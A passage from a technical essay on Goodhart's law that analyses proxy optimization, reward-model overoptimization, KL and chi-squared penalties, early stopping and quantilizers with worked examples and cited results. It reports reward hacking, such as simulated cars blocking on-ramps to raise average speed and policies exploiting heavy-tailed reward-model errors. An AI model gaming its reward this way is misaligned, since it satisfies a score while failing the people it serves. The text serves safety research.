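The true outcome is the proxy minus this loss, so moving to an option with a higher proxy makes the true outcome worse exactly when the loss rises by more than the proxy does. For the true outcome to improve and then decline, the loss must at first grow more slowly than the proxy and later grow faster.

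| | Actual error | Loss | Extra loss per unit of proxy | True outcome as q rises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farmer | 0.1 | 0.05q² | 0.1q | rises until q = 10, then falls |
| Merchant | 0.1 | 0.1q | 0.1 | always rises |
| Investor | 1.5 | 2q | 2 | always falls |

The condition also applies to a choice between two options. Moving from B to A raises the proxy by 2, from 8 to 10. If u\* = −1, the loss rises by 3, from 1 to 4, so the outcome falls from 7 to 6. When u\* is negative, A turns out worse than B if the size of the error exceeds 2/3, the horizon at which their robustness curves cross. The decision maker still has to judge whether an error of that size and direction is plausible.

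### Errors that vary at random

With many options, we can ask how the loss grows on average. Suppose a foundation chooses among projects, half with a true value of 0 and half with a true value of 10. Each project's score is its true value plus an error independent of that value. The foundation can optimize harder by raising the minimum score for funding.

The table compares exponential and power-law errors. With exponential errors, the chance of an error larger than x is e^(−x), so large errors are extremely rare. With power-law errors, the chance is 1/x² for x ≥ 1, so large errors are less rare.

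| Minimum score | Average true value, exponential errors | Average true value, power-law errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 5 | 5 |
| 11 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.1 |

With power-law errors, a minimum score of 11 works very well, but a minimum of 1,000 is hardly better than choosing at random. A score above 1,000 almost always comes from a huge error, and bad projects are nearly as likely as good ones to have such an error.

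Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. If the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected options returns to the average of all options as the threshold rises. If the tail of the errors shrinks faster than exponentially and the true values have no upper limit, the selected options' average true value rises without limit. So independent errors can undo the gains from selection, but in these results they don't push the average below that of all options.

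The outcome can be worse when errors depend on the true value. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case in which options with a low true value tend to have the largest errors. In one version, the errors overall follow the same power law as in the table. The true values average 1 across all options, but only about 0.0025 among those with a proxy score above 20.

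They also study true values and errors that are jointly normal. Let a be the variance of the true values, b the variance of the errors and c their covariance. Each extra unit of score then adds

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

to the expected true value. This is the same at every score, and it is positive whenever score and true value are positively correlated. In the normal case, then, a proxy that is useful at low scores stays useful at high ones. The correlation among the top scorers does fall towards zero, so the score becomes a poor guide to differences between them, but the average true value keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this a benign form of Goodhart's law. It fits Strathern's wording, since the measure gets worse as a measure, and yet it gives no reason to stop optimizing.

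### Objectives that leave something out

The farmer's omitted cost grows with the square of q because the example assumes it does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, derive a similar decline from more basic assumptions. A person's utility is continuous and increases with each of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. A machine maximizes a proxy that is continuous and increases with some of these attributes but ignores the others. It eventually pushes the proxy as high as the constraint allows, or raises it without limit.

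If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the machine could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. This result isn't necessarily bad, because the lowest possible value might be tolerable.

The main theorem therefore adds two conditions. First, for every utility level, the feasible states with at least that much utility must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this loosely as meaning that changing the world too much in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Second, some ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough. For any utility level we choose, if that attribute's lower limit is low enough, optimizing the proxy eventually drives utility to that level or below.

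To prove it, fix a utility level v, and let p be the highest proxy score among feasible states with utility of at least v. This maximum exists because a continuous function reaches a maximum on a compact set. Starting from a state that attains it, the machine can lower an ignored attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state is feasible and scores more than p. By the definition of p, every feasible state that scores more than p has utility below v. A machine that keeps raising the proxy will eventually pass p, and utility will then be below v.

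For a case with numbers, let x be a company's revenue and y the well-being of its customers, both measured from some reference level. The constraint is x + y ≤ 0, and utility is

10 − e^(−x) − e^(−y)

Each extra unit of an attribute adds less than the one before. A machine maximizes x alone, starting from x = −2 and y = 2.

| Revenue x | Well-being y | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 2 | 2.5 |
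| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | −1 | 6.9 |
| 3 | −3 | −10.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −138.4 |

Early on, revenue is scarce, so gaining more of it adds more utility than the lost well-being takes away. At x = 3, more revenue adds utility at a rate of only 0.05 per unit, while the loss of well-being reduces it at a rate of 20. The table also shows that the outcome depends on how far well-being can fall. If it could not fall below −1, the machine would stop past the best point, at a utility of 6.9, which is still well above where it began.

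Without diminishing returns, ignoring an attribute may do no harm. If utility were 2x + y, each unit of revenue would add 2 to utility and take away 1, so maximizing revenue would raise utility without limit. The compactness condition rules this case out because utility stays high however far revenue rises. This is like the merchant's situation, with a loss that always grows more slowly than the gain.

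Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends online content. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality. If these two start at 1 and the other two at 7, utility starts at 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement quality equally, utility climbs to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. Utility falls no further because pushing an attribute below zero uses up capacity under this constraint instead of freeing it. An unlimited loss requires a constraint more like x + y ≤ 0.

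### Objectives with the wrong weights

Optimizing a proxy can lower the true value even when the proxy includes everything that matters. Suppose the true value of a plan is 2a + b, the proxy is a + 2b, and the budget limits a + b to 10. Starting from a = b = 0, the quickest way to raise the proxy is to add two units of b for each unit of a. This also raises the true value, which reaches about 13.3 when the budget runs out. After that, the proxy can be raised only by exchanging a for b, and each unit exchanged adds 1 to the proxy and subtracts 1 from the true value. By the time the plan is all b, the true value has fallen to 10.

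*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the feasible states are bounded, for every state in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse, some proxy leads a powerful enough optimizer there. This proxy rises with every attribute. In the paper's example, a restaurant manager values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction completely if the weights are wrong enough.

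Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the true reward declines in small simulated worlds, such as grids in which an agent must reach a goal. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and mixed the two in varying proportions to produce proxies. As they optimized the proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

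Their explanation is the same as in the budget example. An agent's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and the achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Inside the solid, the agent can move straight towards a higher proxy reward, and the true reward also rises if the two rewards point in roughly the same direction. When the agent reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, which may lower the true reward. The closer the proxy is to the true reward, the less likely this is.

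A proxy that is right almost everywhere can also be unsafe. In another example from Cross and colleagues, a system controls two railway switches, which gives four possible settings. People value them at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The proxy matches the first three values but assigns 1 to the crash.

Settings chosen at random have an average true value of 0.5 and proxy value of 0.75. A system that picks the setting with the highest proxy value causes a crash every time. Cross and colleagues also prove that, in a continuous model of the world, some proxy of this kind passes any test that allows even a small rate of disagreement. They stress that the proof shows only that such proxies exist, and that training might be very unlikely to produce one.

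### Stopping in time

If the true outcome rises before it falls, it is best to optimize only up to a point. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues this for highly capable AI systems that pursue a fixed objective about outcomes. The paper contrasts a robot that acts at random, which will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless, with a superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen objective, which might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. It gives conditions under which a very capable system causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capability by the right amount gives valuable results.

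It is difficult to know where to stop, but the farmer could work it out from a bound on the error. If u is at most h, the guaranteed reward q − hq²/2 is highest at q = 1/h. A farmer who believed that u was at most 0.2 would stop at q = 5 and get 3.75, when the maximum is 5 at q = 10. A farmer who wrongly believed that u was at most 0.01 would continue to q = 100 and get −400.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a similar rule for their simulated worlds. It requires a bound θ on the angle between the directions in which the proxy and the true reward rise fastest. A step can lower the true reward only if θ plus the step's angle to the proxy's direction is more than 90 degrees. The agent should therefore stop when the proxy rises at less than sin θ times its greatest possible rate. In the budget example, θ is about 37 degrees and sin θ is 0.6. Exchanging a for b raises the proxy at only 32% of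 its greatest rate, so the rule stops the optimizer when the budget runs out, at a true value of 13.3.

The rule prevented a decline in all their experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops optimization as soon as any possible true reward within the permitted angle would fall, even if most of the others would still rise. If the actual angle is larger than θ, the decline can be as bad as with no rule.

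Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider updating the proxy during optimization. At each stage, the person includes the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. If the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between updates, utility rises at every stage until the most valuable attributes are equally worth raising. In the example of revenue and well-being, the person would have the machine raise revenue from −2 to 0, where utility reaches its maximum of 8, and then switch the machine off. This method requires no bound on the error, but at each stage the person must know which attributes matter more, including those the proxy leaves out.

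## What happens when AI systems maximize a learned objective?

The farmer's proxy was a formula with one term missing, but developers of language models often have no formula because nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer good. They train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one those people prefer, and adjust the network until it tends to score the preferred answer higher.

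In info-gap terms, an option q is a policy, meaning the probabilities with which a system gives each possible answer. The uncertain quantity u is the true reward function, and its estimate ũ is the reward model. A policy's predicted reward is the average score its answers get from the reward model.

Developers optimize against a reward model in two ways. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n answers to each prompt from the unchanged language model and keep the one with the highest score.

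Researchers usually measure how hard a system has optimized by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. This is the natural logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

Best-of-n can only return answers that the starting policy could have given. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the method's chance of finding a rare exploit therefore depends on the exploit's original probability and the number of draws. If one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model, such an answer turns up in 1% of sets of 10 draws and 63% of sets of 1,000.

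### How the true score rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as optimization continues. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the proxies and scored the answers with the gold model.

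Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score closely followed these curves, where α and β depend on the reward model and the method:

- **Best-of-n:** d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d(α − β log d)

Both curves rise and then fall. The first returns to its starting level at twice the distance d of its peak, and the second at about 2.7 times. The decline is slow in terms of n. If the gold score peaked at n = 100, best-of-n would need about 5 million draws per prompt to lose the whole gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

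A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the score during training. In these experiments the penalty worked like stopping training early, because it did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

The curves show how far the proxy reward diverges from the true reward for one gold model, which is one value of u. They don't give a policy's robustness, because that requires its lowest reward over a set of possible true reward functions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

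Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward is at most

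σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The limit involving K holds because a policy close to the starting one can't have a much higher average. The limit involving M holds because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of m normal draws is on average at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. It is therefore worth moving further from the starting policy only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

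They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gain from best-of-n followed the square root of log M with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. The square root of M gave only 0.803, but log M gave 0.990, so we can't determine the exact formula from this proxy's results. Whether the gain follows log M or its square root, it grows slowly with more data. Multiplying the comparisons by 500 raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

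The model's ideal proxy is the expected true reward given all the comparisons. Optimizing this proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward, for the same reason that the Bayesian correction removes the optimizer's curse. Harder optimization can therefore lower the expected true reward only if the reward model falls short of this ideal.

### Best-of-n at a fixed demand

None of the studies in this section calculates info-gap robustness, and no published study appears to have done so for a reward model. But *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) makes the calculation easy by measuring error as the squared difference between the reward model and the true reward, averaged over the starting policy's answers.

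Let U(h) contain every true reward function for which the square root of this average is at most h. These sets grow with h, and U(0) contains only the reward model's scores for the answers that the starting policy can give. If we ignore any limits on how high or low rewards can go, a policy's guaranteed reward is its average score minus h√C. Here C is what Huang and colleagues call coverage, the average over the policy's answers of their new probability divided by their old one. Setting the guaranteed reward equal to a demand r gives

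ĥ = (average score − r)/√C

or zero if this is negative. This is again the margin divided by the sensitivity.

For best-of-n, C is n²/(2n − 1) if no two answers have the same score. The table is for a starting policy whose scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| n | Average score | Sensitivity √C | Robustness at a demand of 0.5 | At a demand of 1 | At a demand of 2 |
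| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.1 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 22.4 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

At each of these demands, robustness first rises with n because the average score has to exceed the demand. It later falls because the sensitivity grows much faster than the score. A developer who needs a true reward of 0.5 should draw about 10 answers, and one who needs 2 should draw many more. The trade-off and zeroing theorems hold for every row, but the argument against n = 1,000 comes from comparing the rows.

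Huang and colleagues prove that too large an n can make best-of-n worse. They also prove that for any method, error ε and feasible coverage C of at least 16, there are a true reward and a reward model on which some policy with coverage of at most C beats the method by at least ¼ε√C. With an error of 0.05 and a coverage of 100, that is 0.125. They propose a sampling method that penalizes departures from the starting policy much as √C does, and its performance stops changing beyond some n. In their tests on school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, while the new method's accuracy did not fall.

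Another remedy is to lower the scores of unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts badly on answers unlike those it was trained on, so they subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from each answer's score. The reduced score has the form of a guaranteed reward, with the prediction error as the sensitivity and the multiple as the horizon. It is a real guarantee only if the subtracted amount is at least as large as the reward model's actual error.

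They sampled up to 512 answers per question from a language model with 3 billion parameters. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any number of answers n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Questions | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
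| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Yu and colleagues trained the second network only on school mathematics, but the penalty helped on all three sets. On the other two, it worked even better without the reward model's score, when it simply selected the most typical answer. If a developer requires 75% accuracy on school mathematics, the penalized version of best-of-512 meets that requirement and the plain version doesn't. This compares the two methods at a fixed accuracy requirement, but only for this reward model's particular error.

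*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that best-of-n is within a constant factor of the best possible method when the goal is to win comparisons against other answers. It can be far from the best for average reward, which also depends on how much better or worse each answer is.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves, on average, from the starting policy, but a policy can stay close to the starting policy and still have an enormous score. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding a given score falls more slowly than exponentially as that score rises.

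Suppose the reward model's errors follow the power law from the foundation example, so the chance of an error above x is 1/x². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers and average 2,000. If the policy changes so that they occur in 1% of answers, the average score rises by about 20, yet the KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.08.

A policy can achieve the same gain with an even smaller KL divergence. Errors above 100,000 occur once in 10 billion answers. A policy that gives answers with such errors 0.01% of the time gains about 20, with a KL divergence of 0.0013. By favoring answers with even larger errors, a policy can bring the divergence as close to zero as we like while its average score rises without limit. If the true rewards are not heavy-tailed, the average true reward stays close to the starting policy's, because almost all the answers are the same as before.

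With exponential errors, this doesn't work. The chance of an error above 1,000 is e^(−1,000). Raising that chance to 1% requires a KL divergence of about 10 and raises the average error by about 10. Both figures are about the same for errors above 100,000 in 0.01% of answers.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors and true rewards are independent and light-tailed, and true rewards are unbounded, weakening the penalty raises the average true reward without limit. Both results describe what happens in the limit, so neither gives a robustness value for a particular policy at a particular demand. The first result does show that a small KL divergence alone cannot guarantee any improvement on the starting policy.

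Whether the failure occurs in practice depends on the reward model and on which high-scoring policy the training finds. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched directly for text that one of the models scored very highly. If a policy used their highest-scoring text in 1% of its answers, its KL divergence would be 13.35 and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but the errors are probably not independent of the true rewards, and future reward models may behave differently. Capping the reward would rule out this particular failure.

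### Proxies that correlate with the truth

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is harder to exploit in this way. It equals C − 1, where C is the coverage from the best-of-n calculation, so it grows with the ratio of new to old probabilities rather than with its logarithm. In both power-law examples above, it is about 100, although the KL divergence is close to zero.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use it to bound the true reward from below. They observe that people choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under some ordinary pattern of behaviour. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in the situations and actions that arise under a starting policy. They say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the starting policy. Avoiding reward hacking therefore means meeting a fixed demand, that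 the optimized policy do no worse than the starting one.

Suppose a new policy raises the average proxy reward by P. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the starting policy, and let D be the square root of χ². Then the true reward rises by at least

(P − D√(1 − ρ²))/ρ

To prove this, we split the proxy into ρ times the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder with standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most D times this standard deviation. The rest of P must come from the true-reward term, so we divide it by ρ to express it in units of true reward.

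For example, suppose P is 1 and ρ is 0.8. If D is 1.25, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.75)/0.8, or about 0.31. If D is 2, the bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the starting one.

The bound gives a robustness because it stays at or above zero as long as √(1 − ρ²) ≤ P/D. So the first policy is guaranteed to do no worse than before if the correlation is at least 0.6, and the second only if it is at least 0.87. A policy that gains more proxy reward tolerates less error if it moves proportionally further from the starting policy to get it.

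Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five simulated environments. In one, a few automated cars help control traffic. The true reward depends on commuting times, and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the on-ramps, which let motorway traffic move quickly while other drivers waited indefinitely. In another, a controller gives insulin to diabetic patients, and the proxy puts too much weight on insulin's cost.

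The table gives true rewards, where higher is better. A penalty on actions compares what the two policies do in each situation. A penalty on situations and actions also counts how often each situation arises.

| Environment | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
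| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The proxy correlated with the true reward under every starting policy, yet optimizing it without a penalty was always harmful. Situations matter in the insulin task because giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change in actions, but over time it takes patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. For the chatbot, both penalties compare only answers, and their results differ by less than the variation between training runs.

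These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice. The table shows the strength that worked best for each type, but a developer who can't measure the true reward wouldn't know which strength to choose.

### Early stopping as a robustness calculation

An angle can also measure the error in a proxy. In the simulated worlds of Karwowski and colleagues, the angle between two rewards is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

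The researchers rescaled each reward so that the worst policy scored 0 and the best scored 1. They then measured the harm from over-optimization as the drop from the highest true reward reached during optimization to the true reward at the end. Their 30,400 data points covered grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, randomly generated worlds with up to 512 situations, and branching trees. The 19.3% of experiments with a decline include those where the drop was very small. Because the researchers drew the rewards at random, this figure is weak evidence of how often a carefully designed proxy would fail.

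The geometry also explains why declines in the true reward come late. Each time the agent turns at a face of the solid of achievable frequencies, its path makes a wider angle with the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises more slowly and more of the true rewards consistent with the known error would fall.

Now fix the magnitude of the true reward, and let U(h) contain every such reward within an angle h of the proxy. U(0) contains only the proxy, and a larger h adds rewards without removing any, so contraction and nesting both hold. If a step in the agent's path is at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the worst reward in U(h) is at an angle φ + h to the step. The true reward is guaranteed not to fall as long as that total is at most 90 degrees. The step's robustness at a demand of no decline is therefore

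ĥ = 90° − φ

Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop before the first step whose robustness is below θ, the largest angle the designer considers possible. They prove that this stopping point has the highest guaranteed true reward of any policy on the path, provided that the proxy rises more and more slowly along it. So the rule is a worst-case choice at a known horizon, the kind of choice that matches robust satisficing at a suitable demand.

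In the budget example, the proxy is a + 2b, the true value is 2a + b, and a + b can be at most 10. Stopping when the budget runs out gives a = 3.3 and b = 6.7, with a predicted value of 16.7. Continuing until the whole budget goes to b raises the predicted value to 20. The table gives each plan's robustness as an angle.

| Demand | Stop when the budget runs out | Continue to all b |
| --- | --- | --- |
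| 10 | 53° | 37° |
| 14 | 33° | 25° |
| 16 | 16° | 18° |
| 18 | 0° | 10° |
| 20 | 0° | 0° |

The curves cross at an angle of 18.4 degrees and a demand of about 15.8. The exchange of a for b is at 71.6 degrees to the proxy's direction, so its robustness at a demand of no decline is also 18.4 degrees. A designer who is sure that the angle is smaller than 18.4 degrees should continue. Otherwise, stopping has the better guarantee. The actual angle is 37 degrees, and continuing lowers the true value.

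Early stopping usually gave up less reward when the proxy was close to the true reward. A designer who has an expensive way to measure the true reward, such as expert judgement, can estimate θ by using it on a sample of cases. The rule also needs the frequencies of situations and actions, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

### What quantilizers guarantee

A quantilizer limits optimization without estimating an angle. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as an alternative to a maximizer. It starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top share s of the distribution. As s approaches zero, the quantilizer becomes a maximizer over the base distribution's actions, and at s = 1 it imitates the base distribution.

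No action becomes more than 1/s times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so if the proxy omits a cost that is never negative, the average omitted cost is at most 1/s times its average under that distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of choosing from the top 10%, which multiplies the expected cost by at most 10. Best-of-n has the same kind of guarantee, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely.

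This guarantee also leads to a robustness formula. Let U(h) contain every omitted cost that averages at most h under the base distribution. In the worst case, the whole cost falls on the actions that the quantilizer might choose, so its guaranteed reward is its average proxy reward minus h/s. Its robustness at a demand r is

ĥ = s(average proxy reward − r)

or zero if this is negative. Suppose that the base distribution's proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The top share s then averages 10 − 5s.

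| Share chosen from | Average proxy reward | Robustness at a demand of 5 | At a demand of 8 | At a demand of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 50% | 7.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 20% | 9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 9.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Top 1% | 9.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The most robust share is 1 − r/10, which is 50% at a demand of 5 and 10% at a demand of 9. A maximizer's robustness is essentially zero at all three demands, even at 5, where its predicted reward is twice what is needed, because the sets U(h) allow a cost that is small on average to be huge on the one action the maximizer takes. With less pessimistic sets, harder optimization might be safe.

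MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing. Unlike in robust satisficing, the designer sets s directly and doesn't have to state a demand, but the formula shows how a demand could determine s.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares the guarantees of quantilizers, imitation and full optimization under different kinds of reward error. Quantilizers have the best guarantee when the omitted part of the reward can be very negative but has an upper limit. If it has a lower limit but no upper limit, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee. If it has neither limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

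Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games with flawed proxies. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards, so the optimizer made the robot lean until it fell over. Quantilizers got a higher true reward than the optimizer in all three tasks. But they clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, when they imitated the top 1% of demonstrations, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

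Long tasks are also difficult because, as Taylor showed, ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a system chooses from the top 10% separately at each of 10 steps, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10 billion times as likely as under the base distribution. The guarantee for the whole sequence then gives almost no protection, even though each step is only mildly optimized.
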